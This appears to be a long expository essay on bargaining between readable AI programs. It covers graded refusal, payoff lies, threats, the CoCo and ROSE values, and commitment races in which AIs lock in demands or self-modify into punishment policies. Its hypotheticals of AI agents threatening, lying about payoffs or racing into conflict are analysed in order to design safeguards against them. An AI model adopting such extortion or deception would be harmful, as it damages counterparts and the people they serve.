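Each player i has a finite set of actions and chooses a probability for each. An outcome r lists every player's choice of probabilities, and rᵢ is player i's part of it. The player's payoff Uᵢ(r) changes continuously with r. Player i also has a *fair set* Fᵢ, which contains the outcomes where it does not consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes where player i exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within F, the set of outcomes that belong to every player's fair set.

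This would fail if F were empty, so Garrabrant puts a condition on the fair sets. Roughly, each player must have some way to avoid exploitation, whatever the others do. More precisely, for every outcome r there must be a nonempty set fᵢ(r) of choices that player i could make without feeling exploited, and Fᵢ must consist of exactly those outcomes where rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r). The set fᵢ(r) must contain every mixture of the choices in it. The map fᵢ must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of outcomes and acceptable choices approaches a limit, the limiting choice is acceptable at the limiting outcome.

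The theorem states that F then contains at least one Pareto optimal outcome.

1. Combine the players' rules into one map, which takes an outcome r to all the outcomes in which every player makes an acceptable reply to r.
2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps of this kind. It guarantees an outcome r that is among its own acceptable replies.
3. In that outcome, every player's choice is acceptable to that player, so r belongs to every fair set and F is not empty. F is also compact, so any continuous payoff has a maximum on it.
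4. Keep only the outcomes in F that are best for player 1. Among those, keep the ones that are best for player 2, and so on. Any outcome that remains at the end is Pareto optimal in F, because an improvement on it would have replaced it at one of these steps.

Garrabrant applies the procedure to a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and get 2q − p and 2p − q. Each thinks it fair to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. A player that gets less than 1.1 requires the other to fall short of 0.8 by a tenth as much. The best outcome that both accept is p = q = 23/30, which gives each about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, and full cooperation would give them 1 each.

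The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome or a unique one. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and accepts any outcome in which it does so as fair, while player 1 objects only to cooperating more than player 2 does. Every value of p is then acceptable to both and Pareto optimal, so the procedure could give player 2 any payoff from −1 to 1. A sequel, also titled *Cooperative Oracles*, shows that a bystander can also cause problems. If a third player has no actions and its payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs, no outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, so even mutual defection counts as Pareto optimal. The sequel generalises the procedure to handle such bystanders. A designer using the simple version should decide in advance whose payoffs count.

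### Refusing with a probability

Descending lists work only if both sides take part, but graded refusal also works for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the ultimatum game. In the standard version, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6 and offers $4. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), suggests accepting with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair offer would have earned. The responder still gets the $4 most of the time.

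More generally, suppose the proposer demands D for itself, the responder thinks it deserves F, and its fallback is d. The responder accepts with a probability just under

(F − d) / (D − d).

This formula uses only the proposer's payoffs and doesn't change if someone rescales them, unlike the penalty rate in a descending list.

In Yudkowsky's version of the rule for the $10 game, the responder accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5, with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the proposer's average payoff falls slightly as the offer gets lower.

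| Offer to responder | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A reader of the 2013 post proposed nearly the same rule, with Alice accepting (11, 13) with probability 80%. Bob would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as he would get at her fair point. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, points out that Bob would have no reason to prefer the fair offer, so the probability has to be slightly lower. Other rules also discourage unfair offers, such as accepting an offer of 40% of the money with probability 40%. But a responder following that rule refuses far more often than necessary, while one using graded refusal accepts almost as often as possible without rewarding the proposer.

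People in experiments also refuse unfair offers more often as the offers get worse, but they refuse more often than is needed to deter them. In figures that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted $4 out of $10 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%, so a proposer who offered $1 averaged only $1.80. They were much more willing to accept $2 if they knew that the experimenter had prohibited larger offers. An agent should likewise compare an offer with what the proposer could have offered.

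The responder's random draw must be unpredictable. If the proposer can read the code that generates the draw, including the starting value, it can wait until the responder will accept a greedy demand and make the demand then. The agents can avoid this by waiting until the proposer has made its offer, then taking the draw from a shared source that neither can predict or control.

### What the disagreement costs in the data centre

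If A proposes its fair point, (8, 6), B accepts with probability just under 6.4/8 = 0.8, because B's egalitarian standard gives A 6.4. If B proposes its own fair point, (6.4, 6.4), A accepts with probability just under 6/6.4, or about 0.94, because A's Nash standard gives B 6. The table ignores the tiny reductions that put each probability just under its ratio.

| Procedure | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Chance of no agreement |
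|---|---|---|---|
| Each insists on its own fair point | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A proposes, B uses graded refusal | 6.4 | 4.8 | 20% |
| B proposes, A uses graded refusal | 6 | 6 | 6% |
| Armstrong's rule | 6.4 | 6 | 0% |

Compared with Armstrong's rule, the responder bears all the extra loss, so each agent would rather propose. B loses 1.2 when A proposes, and A loses 0.4 when B proposes. B loses more because A's proposal gives A 25% more than B thinks fair, while B's proposal gives B less than 7% more than A thinks fair.

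Two programs that can read each other don't need to compete over who proposes. Each can read the other's standard of fairness, calculate the outcome (6.4, 6), subtract a small penalty and run the lottery. This seems a better default than graded refusal, which they can keep for counterparts that make only take-it-or-leave-it offers.

B would get 6 if it always accepted (8, 6), so by sometimes refusing it gives up 1.2 on average to stop A from profiting from that proposal. Refusing makes sense only if A, or agents like it, take B's policy into account when they decide what to propose.

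Another weakness of the formula is that it depends on the proposer's gain but not on the responder's loss. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with one equilibrium worth (15, 10) and another worth (1, 11). Suppose the first player thinks (15, 10) is fair, and both players get 0 if they don't agree. Under graded refusal, the first player accepts (1, 11) with probability just under 10/11. The second player then averages about 10, so it loses almost nothing by demanding (1, 11), but the first player's average drops from 15 to 0.91.

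Yudkowsky's advice to end the descending list early applies here, and Stastny and colleagues suggest where to end it. They note that no impartial welfare function favours (1, 11), because it has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for whoever gets least. An agent could apply graded refusal to demands that some impartial standard supports and reject the rest outright. B's egalitarian proposal would receive graded refusal.

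### When the other side won't follow the rule

Graded refusal removes the reward for greedy proposals, but it doesn't stop a responder from claiming a greedy standard. Suppose B's program treats (4, 7), a coin toss between the shared schedule and priority for B, as fair. It accepts that deal every time and rejects any proposal that gives A more than 4 just often enough to keep A's average below 4. If A reads this code and picks its best reply, it proposes (4, 7), so B gains by misstating its standard.

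A proposer therefore needs a matching rule. Yudkowsky argues that if a responder in the $10 game accepts nothing below $9, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the responder averages less than $5. Against B's program, A should accept B's terms with probability just under 6/7, since A thinks B deserves 6. On average, A then gets about 3.4 and B gets just under 6. A does worse in that encounter than it would by giving in, but B no longer gains by claiming a false standard of fairness.

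DiGiovanni doubts that other agents will respond as this reasoning requires. Committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem if nearly every agent does the same, or if the other side chooses its best reply to your policy. But other agents may commit without looking at your policy, just as you commit without adapting to theirs. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived this graded refusal from basic principles of rational choice, so it is a proposal about what agents could do rather than a prediction of what they will do.

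DiGiovanni also gives a reason why an agent might decline to use descending lists. Suppose B demands (4, 7) and thinks A is 90% likely to give way, because A fears getting 0. B's expected payoff is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If both agree to use the lists, A no longer has to fear getting 0, so it may hold firm at (8, 6), and B then gets at most 6. B therefore prefers not to use the lists, even though they would protect both sides from getting 0.

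A could reply by committing to demand no more when B joins than it would have demanded otherwise. B would then have to verify what A would have demanded if B hadn't joined, which is harder than reading what A's program does now. This may be possible if A's program has a short bargaining module in which the demand is a fixed line of code that doesn't depend on whether B joins.

### When some agents are easy to exploit

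A proposer may not know which agent it faces. In Yudkowsky's example, most responders accept an offer of $3 with probability 70%, but some "doves" accept it with probability 90%. The proposer averages $4.90 against an ordinary responder and $6.30 against a dove. If more than 1 in 14 responders are doves, offering $3 earns the proposer more on average than the $5 from an even split, so all responders get unfair offers more often.

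The ordinary responders can restore the incentive by refusing more often. They must accept $3 with a probability below about 67% if a fifth of the population are doves, and below about 53% if half are. This may partly explain why people refuse low offers so often. It also gives a responder a good reason to make its code readable. A proposer that knows the responder is not a dove can't expect to profit from an unfair offer, so the responder can use the gentler rule.

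A comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about the rule, points out that accepting low offers with some probability lets an overoptimistic proposer hope to get lucky, whereas under a fixed threshold a low offer would clearly fail. This difference matters with people, and perhaps with language models that reason loosely about odds, but not with a program that calculates average payoffs correctly.

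### Second offers and outside options

The calculations so far assume that the proposer gets its fallback after a refusal. Yudkowsky's post warns that this may be false. Suppose a buyer insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips, and the seller agrees but supplies only half the paperclips, so that the buyer ends up worse off than at the fair price. If a second seller makes the same offer, the buyer can get the full number at the low price and avoid the penalty.

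The solution is to replace d in the formula with what the proposer can really expect after a refusal. Suppose B could rent a machine worth 4 to it if talks failed. A's Nash point would still be (8, 6), but A should accept B's proposal of (6.4, 6.4) with a probability below (6 − 4) / (6.4 − 4) = 0.83, down from 0.94. If A doesn't know about the rental and keeps using 0.94, B averages 0.94 × 6.4 + 0.06 × 4, or about 6.25. B therefore gains by making the unfair proposal, since A's fair outcome would give it only 6.

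A proposer that can make a second offer after a refusal also has an outside option. In the discussion of Samin's post, one participant considers a responder that might refuse a 9:1 split but would then accept an even one. If it accepts the first offer half the time, the proposer averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = $7 and the responder averages $3. The formula sets the probability of accepting the first offer to 0, because the proposer expects its full fair share after a refusal. Samin therefore suggests always rejecting early offers from a counterpart that is likely to improve them, and using graded refusal only on its final offer. The participants found no rule that safely allows renegotiation for honest reasons, such as when a fallback turns out to be worse than expected.

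### Errors and lies about payoffs

Graded refusal also depends on knowing how much the proposer gains. B's proposal of (6.4, 6.4) combines the shared schedule 80% of the time with priority for B 20% of the time. Suppose A believes priority is worth 8 to B, but it is actually worth 10. The proposal is then worth 6.8 to B, and A should accept it with a probability below 6/6.8, or 0.88. If A uses 0.94 instead, B averages almost 6.4 and gains from the unfair proposal.

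A can allow for errors in its estimate of B's payoff from the proposal by refusing more often. If it thinks the estimate could be 10% too low, it should accept with probability 6/(1.1 × 6.4), or about 0.85. When the estimate is correct, these extra refusals reduce A's average from 6 to about 5.5, so it is worth giving up some payoff to get better information about B's payoffs.

Lies can do much more damage, because they can change the fair point. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) showed that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single arrangement that both sides prefer to no agreement. The liar reports that every other arrangement is worse than no agreement, and adjusts the reported utilities where necessary to rule out lotteries.

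In the data centre, B could report that the shared schedule is worth −100 to it and that priority for A is worth −200, while truthfully reporting its own priority as 8. The Nash rule would then choose priority for B about 96% of the time and the shared schedule otherwise. A would average 0.30, and B's true average would be 7.93. Graded refusal wouldn't protect A, because this lottery is A's own fair point on the reported numbers and A would accept it every time. If both sides lie like this, they usually end up with the fallback.

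In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong generalises the result to every bargaining solution and discusses several remedies. An agent can inspect the other's code and history to learn what it values, or hide its own payoffs so that a liar doesn't know which lie to tell. It can also bargain with many agents at once, which makes it harder for a liar to invent one set of false payoffs that exploits them all. Inspection works best if the payoffs come from something observable, such as completed jobs.

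The agents could instead let a fair coin decide who picks the arrangement. Neither would then gain by misreporting its payoffs, since the winner just chooses its own priority. But their average payoffs would be only (5, 4), well below the (6.4, 6) they could reach by reporting honestly, even with different standards of fairness.

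## Responding to threats

Unlike a lie, which changes the payoffs an agent reports, a threat changes what will actually happen if talks fail. Suppose B commits to flooding the data centre's network with junk traffic unless A agrees to a deal. The traffic would lower A's payoff by 4 and B's by 1, so the payoffs without a deal would be (−4, −1) instead of (0, 0).

### What counts as a threat

A threat is a commitment to do something that harms both sides, made only to change the other side's behaviour. One can test for this by asking what B would do if it knew that A would never respond. B would not send the traffic, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing.

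A high demand is not a threat in this sense. If B insists on the coin toss worth (4, 7) and walks away when A refuses, A gets 0, the same as it would have had without B. An outside option isn't a threat either. If B can rent a machine worth 4, it will rent it if talks fail, whatever A does. Similarly, a bank that repossesses a house wants its money back, whether or not its warning persuades the borrower to pay.

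Extortion and ordinary bargaining call for different responses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while striking an ordinary bargain does not encourage others to harm you.

It is sometimes hard to tell a threat from a refusal. When A rejects (4, 7), it also gives up something to influence B. But a refusal leaves B at the fallback, while the junk traffic pushes A below it. This distinction works only if both sides agree on the fallback. In Chicken, one driver may announce they will go straight unless the other agrees to a fair coin toss. That driver sees this as insisting on fairness, and the other sees it as a threat to crash.

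A harmful act may also be slightly profitable for the agent that does it. Suppose B can run a job that earns it 1 but overheats A's machines and costs A 10. B would run the job even if A never responded, so A might reasonably pay B a little over 1 to stop. But B's owner may have written the job only because they expected A to pay.

An owner could train B to enjoy A's losses. B would then send the junk traffic even if it expected no concession, so the test would not identify a threat. A designer should therefore apply the test to the owner too, by asking whether the owner would have trained B this way if nobody gave in to threats.

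### How a threat moves the fallback

B's threat can work even if B never sends the traffic, because most fairness standards measure each agent's gain from the fallback.

| Rule | Fair point without the threat | Fair point with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (6.4, 6.4) | (4, 7) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.62, 6.10) | (7.2, 6.2) |
| Nash | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |

The egalitarian rule now requires x_A + 4 = x_B + 1. On the part of the frontier where x_B = 8 − x_A/4, this gives (4, 7). Each agent gains 8 over the new fallback, but A's fallback is lower than B's. A would accept this deal as fair by its own rule, so graded refusal would not protect it.

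The Nash point stays at (8, 6) only because the frontier has a corner there. Moving from the shared schedule towards priority for B, A loses 4 for every 1 that B gains. The Nash point moves in that direction only when A's gain over the fallback is more than four times B's. With the threat, their gains at the shared schedule are 12 and 7. If A lost 28 from the traffic instead of 4, the gains would be 36 and 7, and the Nash point would move to (4, 7).

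Side payments remove the corner. If the payoffs are in dollars, the agents can divide $14 in any way, and the Nash rule gives them $7 each when there is no threat. With the threat, agreeing is worth $19 more to the two agents combined than failing to agree. The rule gives each agent $9.50 more than its fallback payoff, so A ends up with $5.50 and B with $8.50. The threat therefore gains B $1.50, which is half the difference between the harm to A and the cost to B if B carried it out.

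If B is certain that A will give in, B has no more to lose from a large threat than from a small one. The main restraint on B is the risk that A refuses or that B's program sends the traffic by mistake. B can reduce this risk by threatening only a chance of harm.

### Bargaining when both sides can threaten

Nash's original bargaining theory took the fallback as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to situations where players can make threats. Each player first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. These choices set the fallback, and the players then apply the Nash rule. Each player therefore chooses the threat that gives it the best final deal, even if it would hate to carry it out.

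Suppose A can also threaten to slow B's jobs, at a cost of $6 to B and $2 to itself. If both agents make their threats, failing to agree would leave A with a loss of $6 and B with a loss of $7, and they divide the $14 as $7.50 for A and $6.50 for B. Each agent does better by threatening, whatever the other does. Both end up with close to the $7 they would have received without threats, but a breakdown would now be much worse for both.

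Nash's theory requires players to carry out their threats when talks fail. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. Readable programs also make enforcement easier, because agent A can read agent B's code to confirm that B's promises and threats are binding.

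When players can make side payments, the main theories of bargaining with threats agree. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the common answer a simple formula, the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value. If U_A and U_B are the payoffs in money, it is

- for A: ½ × max(U_A + U_B) + ½ × v
- for B: ½ × max(U_A + U_B) − ½ × v

The first term splits the largest total equally. The number v is the difference U_A − U_B that A can guarantee in an imaginary contest where A tries to make that difference as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible.

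In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between the beach, which has 200 customers, and the airport, which has 80. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

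The highest total is $680, when vendor 1 has the beach to itself. In the imaginary contest both go to the beach, and v is 300 − 100 = 200. The CoCo value is therefore 340 + 100 = $440 for vendor 1 and 340 − 100 = $240 for vendor 2. To reach these payoffs, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160.

Neither vendor is making a threat here, since each would go to the beach for its own profit without a deal. In other games, the same formula rewards threats. In the data centre game, v is 0 without B's junk traffic and −3 with it, which gives the same $5.50 and $8.50 as before.

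### Removing the reward for threats

The CoCo value gives agents a reason to invent new ways to hurt each other. The forum author Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that if you gain a free action that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it.

Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that gaining an option should never make a player worse off, one of five that Kalai and Kalai use to justify the value. This condition fails in Chicken. A sensible opponent will swerve if your car was built without a steering wheel, but can demand that you swerve half the time once you have one.

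One fix is to count only fallbacks that each side would really choose if talks failed. In the data centre, B would not send the traffic at that point, so the fallback would remain (0, 0). But many games have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. A reader also objected that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, as when B's owner trains it to enjoy A's losses.

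In 2022 Diffractor proposed another solution, the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. It imagines that a coin toss decides who moves first. The agent that moves first commits to an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate. With two players who can pay each other, the ROSE value is

- for A: ½ × max(U_A + U_B) + ½ × (S_A − S_B)
- for B: ½ × max(U_A + U_B) + ½ × (S_B − S_A)

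S_A is the most that A can extract by moving first. With each action A could commit to, it can extract the largest total that B's reply could produce, minus the most that B could get by replying selfishly. S_A is the largest of these amounts, and S_B is the same quantity for B.

In the data centre, A extracts $8 by naming the shared schedule, because the total is $14 and B could get $6 for itself. A extracts $10 by naming priority for its own jobs, so S_A is 10. Similarly, S_B is 8. The ROSE value is therefore $8 for A and $6 for B, which is what they get from the shared schedule with no payment.

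Now suppose B gets a button that destroys $4 of A's payoff, whatever A does, at no cost to B. Pressing it lowers both the total and the most A could get for itself by $4, so S_B doesn't change. The ROSE value stays at (8, 6), while the CoCo value moves from (7, 7) to (5, 9). B's junk traffic doesn't change the ROSE value either, because B could already extract $8 by moving first, and ROSE never gives an agent more than its best outcome in the game.

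Diffractor proved that buttons of this kind never change the ROSE value, that the outcome is efficient, and that each player gets at least its secure amount. These results assume that players can make binding payments and know each other's payoffs. Diffractor has not extended them to games with private information.

A threat to harm the other agent only if it makes certain choices can still be profitable. Suppose B chooses between a schedule worth $2 to A and $10 to B, and another worth $6 to A and $5 to B. If A can only offer payments, the ROSE value is (2, 10). A then finds a way to make the first schedule cost B an extra $6, at a cost of $1 to itself. B's best selfish reply is now the second schedule, so A can get $6 instead of $2 by moving first, and the ROSE value becomes (4, 8). Threatening to cost B $600 would give the same result, so making a threat more severe need not increase the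 profit from it.

Costs that an agent has already paid also pose a difficulty. A baker with a finished loaf can sell it or throw it away, so under ROSE a customer pays about a cent for it. The baker can recover the cost of the ingredients only by agreeing on a price before baking.

Without side payments, a game can have several ROSE points. The data centre game has three, at (8, 6), (5, 6.75) and about (8.67, 4). B's threat doesn't change them, because a fallback matters here only if it limits the most an agent could demand. But A and B would still have to choose one. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over the remaining points and expects this to narrow the dispute quickly, but has not proved it.

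Ray and Vohra (2024) treat outside options in a similar way when groups bargain. The agreement must give a coalition at least what it could secure on its own, but the rule does not subtract that amount from the members' payoffs as it would subtract a fallback. A designer could treat B's rental machine like this. If the machine's value of 4 became B's fallback, the egalitarian point would move from (6.4, 6.4) to (3.2, 7.2). Treating the 4 as a minimum would leave the point at (6.4, 6.4), because B already gets more than 4 there.

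The designer's simplest safeguard is to define the fallback as what each agent would do for its own benefit if the other could not respond. A's program then calculates its fair point from (0, 0) even after B has threatened it, though it still has to decide how to respond to the threat.

### Giving in and refusing

Suppose A's code accepts any deal that is better for A than the threatened harm. B can read the code, threaten to send the traffic, and demand priority for its own jobs. A accepts because 0 is better than −4, so B gets 8 instead of 6. Any other agent that reads the code can do the same.

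If A's code always refuses, B gets −1 by making the threat and carrying it out, and 6 by bargaining fairly. Without access to A's code, B would expect to gain from the threat if it thought A was more than 7/9 (about 78%) likely to give in. When B can read the code, it knows the chance is 0. A designer who wants an agent to refuse threats should therefore put the refusal in the small program that counterparts can inspect, because they won't be deterred by a refusal they can't see.

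B might carry out the threat anyway to gain a reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that doing so makes later threats more credible and may make others afraid, as it can when members of the mafia do it. On balance, its author expects such signals to hurt the threatener in most cases, but calls this far from clear.

A target can deter threats without refusing every time. Mikhail Samin's 2024 post extends graded refusal to threats, so that the target refuses just often enough to make threatening unprofitable. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If they toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other should swerve with probability 97%. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 from the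 coin toss. The other driver averages about −4, compared with −100 for never swerving.

In the data centre, suppose B demands (4, 7) and threatens (−4, −1). A thinks B deserves 6, so A should give in with probability just under 7/8. B then averages just under 6, and A averages about 3. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all.

Samin expects capable agents to read such a policy, see that threats won't benefit them, and rarely make them. Under this policy, A also treats B's threat the same way whether B made it before or after A published its code.

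### When refusal does not deter

A's policy of ignoring threats deters B only if B takes the policy into account. B may instead ignore it, just as A ignores B's threat, and threaten everyone because most agents give in. DiGiovanni makes the same objection to graded refusal in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

Yudkowsky defends such policies in a reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An updateless agent acts on new information as its past self would have wanted. He argues that learning about a threat can't hurt such an agent, and that others should not be able to profit by punishing it for what it learned. The response is that agents still have to decide in advance when their actions should depend on what others do, and no rule settles this independently of their beliefs. Two updateless agents with different beliefs can therefore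 choose policies that clash.

Other threats were fixed before A's policy was visible. Refusing them leaves A worse off than giving in and cannot change what B has already done, although it may deter agents that read A's code later. Suppose some of the agents A meets threaten it regardless of its policy, and the rest threaten only when they gain from it. Every agent that threatens demands (4, 7), and the others accept the shared schedule. If A always gives in, every agent threatens it and it gets 4. The table shows how common agents that threaten regardless can be before always giving in becomes the better policy for A.

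| Harm to A if B carries out the threat | A always refuses | A gives in 7/8 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 80% |
| 40 | 8% | 42% |
| 400 | 1% | 7% |

Against a stubborn threatener, A does much better by giving in with probability 7/8 than by always refusing, because it suffers the harm in only one encounter out of eight. But that probability depends only on B's payoffs, so it stays the same however large the harm to A is. If the threatened harm is 400, A averages −46.5 against a stubborn threatener, whereas it would get 4 by always giving in.

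Agents also have a reason to appear unresponsive to incentives. A driver swerves to avoid a falling boulder because refusing to swerve wouldn't prevent future rockfalls. If agents give in to unresponsive programs for the same reason, an owner can send a simple script that makes a demand and cannot negotiate. Samin proposes treating the script as a threat if someone built it to influence the target. The target then needs to know why the owner built the script, which its code may not show.

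Refusing to yield to threats can be dangerous even between well-meaning agents, because they may disagree about what counts as a threat. Suppose two drivers each refuse to yield to threats. If each classifies the other's demand for a coin toss, or for the right of way, as a threat, both go straight and crash. A program should therefore state its fallback and the evidence it uses to classify an act as a threat, so that the other side can contest the classification before either commits.

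When a threat is very severe, no probability of giving in is good for A, because a low one exposes it to terrible harm from stubborn agents and a high one may make threats profitable. A designer may do better to reduce the harm done when agents fail to agree, for example with surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless.

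## Deciding when to commit, and facing agents that commit first

A refusal to give in deters only the agents that learn of it before they commit. An agent can also gain by being the first to commit to an ordinary demand, because the other may then have to choose between a poor deal and no deal. Both agents therefore have a reason to hurry, and if they do, they may commit to incompatible demands.

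### Programs that play hardball

Hardball means committing to a demand above what the other side thinks fair, so that it must give in or take the fallback. This is a gamble against a human opponent, but it may not be one against a readable program, because a program playing hardball can check in advance whether its opponent will give in. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, for example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree.

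Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 hours of computing time. If they fight, they waste those hours and each loses another 20. Alice's payoff depends on Bob's program.

| Bob's program | Can Alice's program prove that it gives in? | Payoff to Alice | Payoff to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything better than a fight | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Never accepts less than 50 | No | 50 | 50 |
| Is a copy of Alice's program | No | 50 | 50 |
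| Always demands 60 | No | −20 | −20 |

Bob gets nothing with the first program, although it seems the most reasonable of the four. It never causes a fight and always makes the best reply to whatever Alice does, and he gets nothing because Alice's program can prove this. The second program is cruder but earns 50. Two copies of Alice's program also split the hours evenly. No condition in their code makes either copy accept zero, so neither finds the proof it searches for.

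Alice therefore loses nothing by bargaining hard in this way against a firm opponent that wants half, and she gains whenever she meets one that gives way.

Bob could protect himself by being hard to predict, but he does better to stay readable and use graded refusal. Alice's program only searches for proofs up to a certain length, so it settles for half if the proof that Bob will surrender is longer than that. But code that is hard to analyse also loses the cooperation of programs like FairBot. With graded refusal, if Bob accepts a demand for everything with a probability below 58%, Alice averages less than 50 by making it.

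Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

### Commitment races

Bob can also protect himself by committing before Alice does. If both reason this way, they are in a commitment race, which Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*.

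The argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, just as the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins a game of Chicken.

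Which agent commits first depends on how much each knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on which acts earlier in time. If Bob works out today what Alice will commit to next year and adapts to it, he is already moving second. Learning about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war. This could happen even though the two standards may recommend nearly the same split, as they do in the data centre example. Both agents committed in order to defend themselves, but because they punish instead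 of just walking away, they may end up far below the fallback.

All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to carrying out the threat.

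People rarely get into fights like this, though they sometimes do, particularly where no authority can stop them. Kokotajlo argues that AIs may be more prone to them because an AI can make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, others can verify that commitment more easily, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against or care little about reputation. Kokotajlo presents this tentatively, as a risk that deserves more work and not as the default outcome, and gives no cases of AI systems that have raced in this way.

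### When locking in a demand pays

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in 60% before either sees the other's choice.

Suppose the resource is worth 100. If both agents lock in, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither does, each gets 50. Let q be the probability that the other agent locks in.

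- Locking in is worth 60 × (1 − q) on average.
- Waiting is worth 50 × (1 − q) + 40 × q, or 50 − 10q.

Locking in is better if q is below 0.2. If a clash leaves each side with −100 instead of 0, locking in is worth 60 − 160q and is better only if q is below 1/15, or about 0.07.

The prospect of a more damaging conflict therefore makes agents more cautious, but mistaken beliefs can still lead them into one. If each agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will lock in, each expects 52 from locking in and 49.5 from waiting, so both lock in and lose 100.

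If an agent locks in a demand of D and each side loses c in a clash, locking in is the better choice when q, the chance that the other agent also locks in, is below (D − 50) / (50 + c). This threshold rises with D, so greedier demands are more tempting than they look.

| Demand that each agent can lock in | Locking in pays if q is below (clash leaves both with 0) | Locking in pays if q is below (clash costs each 100) |
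|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The thresholds rise because an agent that waits may have to settle for only 10 when the other demands 90, so it has less to lose by risking a clash. These figures assume that an agent always gives way to a lock it sees in time, and the case for locking in depends heavily on that assumption.

Faster verification helps only if the agents aren't racing. Suppose each agent locks in at a random moment during a day, unless it has already seen the other's lock. If verification takes six hours, they clash 44% of the time, and if it takes one hour, 8%. But since the first to lock in gets 60, both would rather lock in at the start of the day, and then even a one-minute verification delay is enough for a clash.

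### Why a promise to back down may not help

Each agent could commit to demanding 60 but drop to 40 if the other has already committed to an incompatible demand. But others can exploit a program that backs down, so an agent may decide to keep its commitment unconditional, as the Center on Long-Term Risk warns.

Whether that decision makes sense depends on which opponents the agent expects to meet. Some opponents, called readers, inspect its code and choose their best reply. Others commit to 60 without inspecting its code.

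| B's commitment | Payoff to B against a reader | Payoff to B against a blind opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 60, whatever happens | 60 | 0 |
| 60, but 40 if the demands clash | 40 | 40 |

The unconditional lock does better on average if more than two thirds of opponents are readers. If a clash means a loss of 100, that threshold rises to 87.5%. So the exception is a good idea for an agent that is unsure about its opponents and has a lot to lose, but an agent confident enough of meeting readers will leave it out, and two such agents will clash if they meet.

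A designer who includes such an exception should limit how far the program backs down. If B promises to accept whatever the other side leaves, a reader can demand 90, and B gets 10 instead of 40. The unconditional lock then does better even if only 44% of opponents are readers.

DiGiovanni points out that renegotiation programs, one kind of safe Pareto improvement, avoid this weakness. They offer nothing extra to a counterpart that raised its demand because of the offer.

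### Do only foolish agents race?

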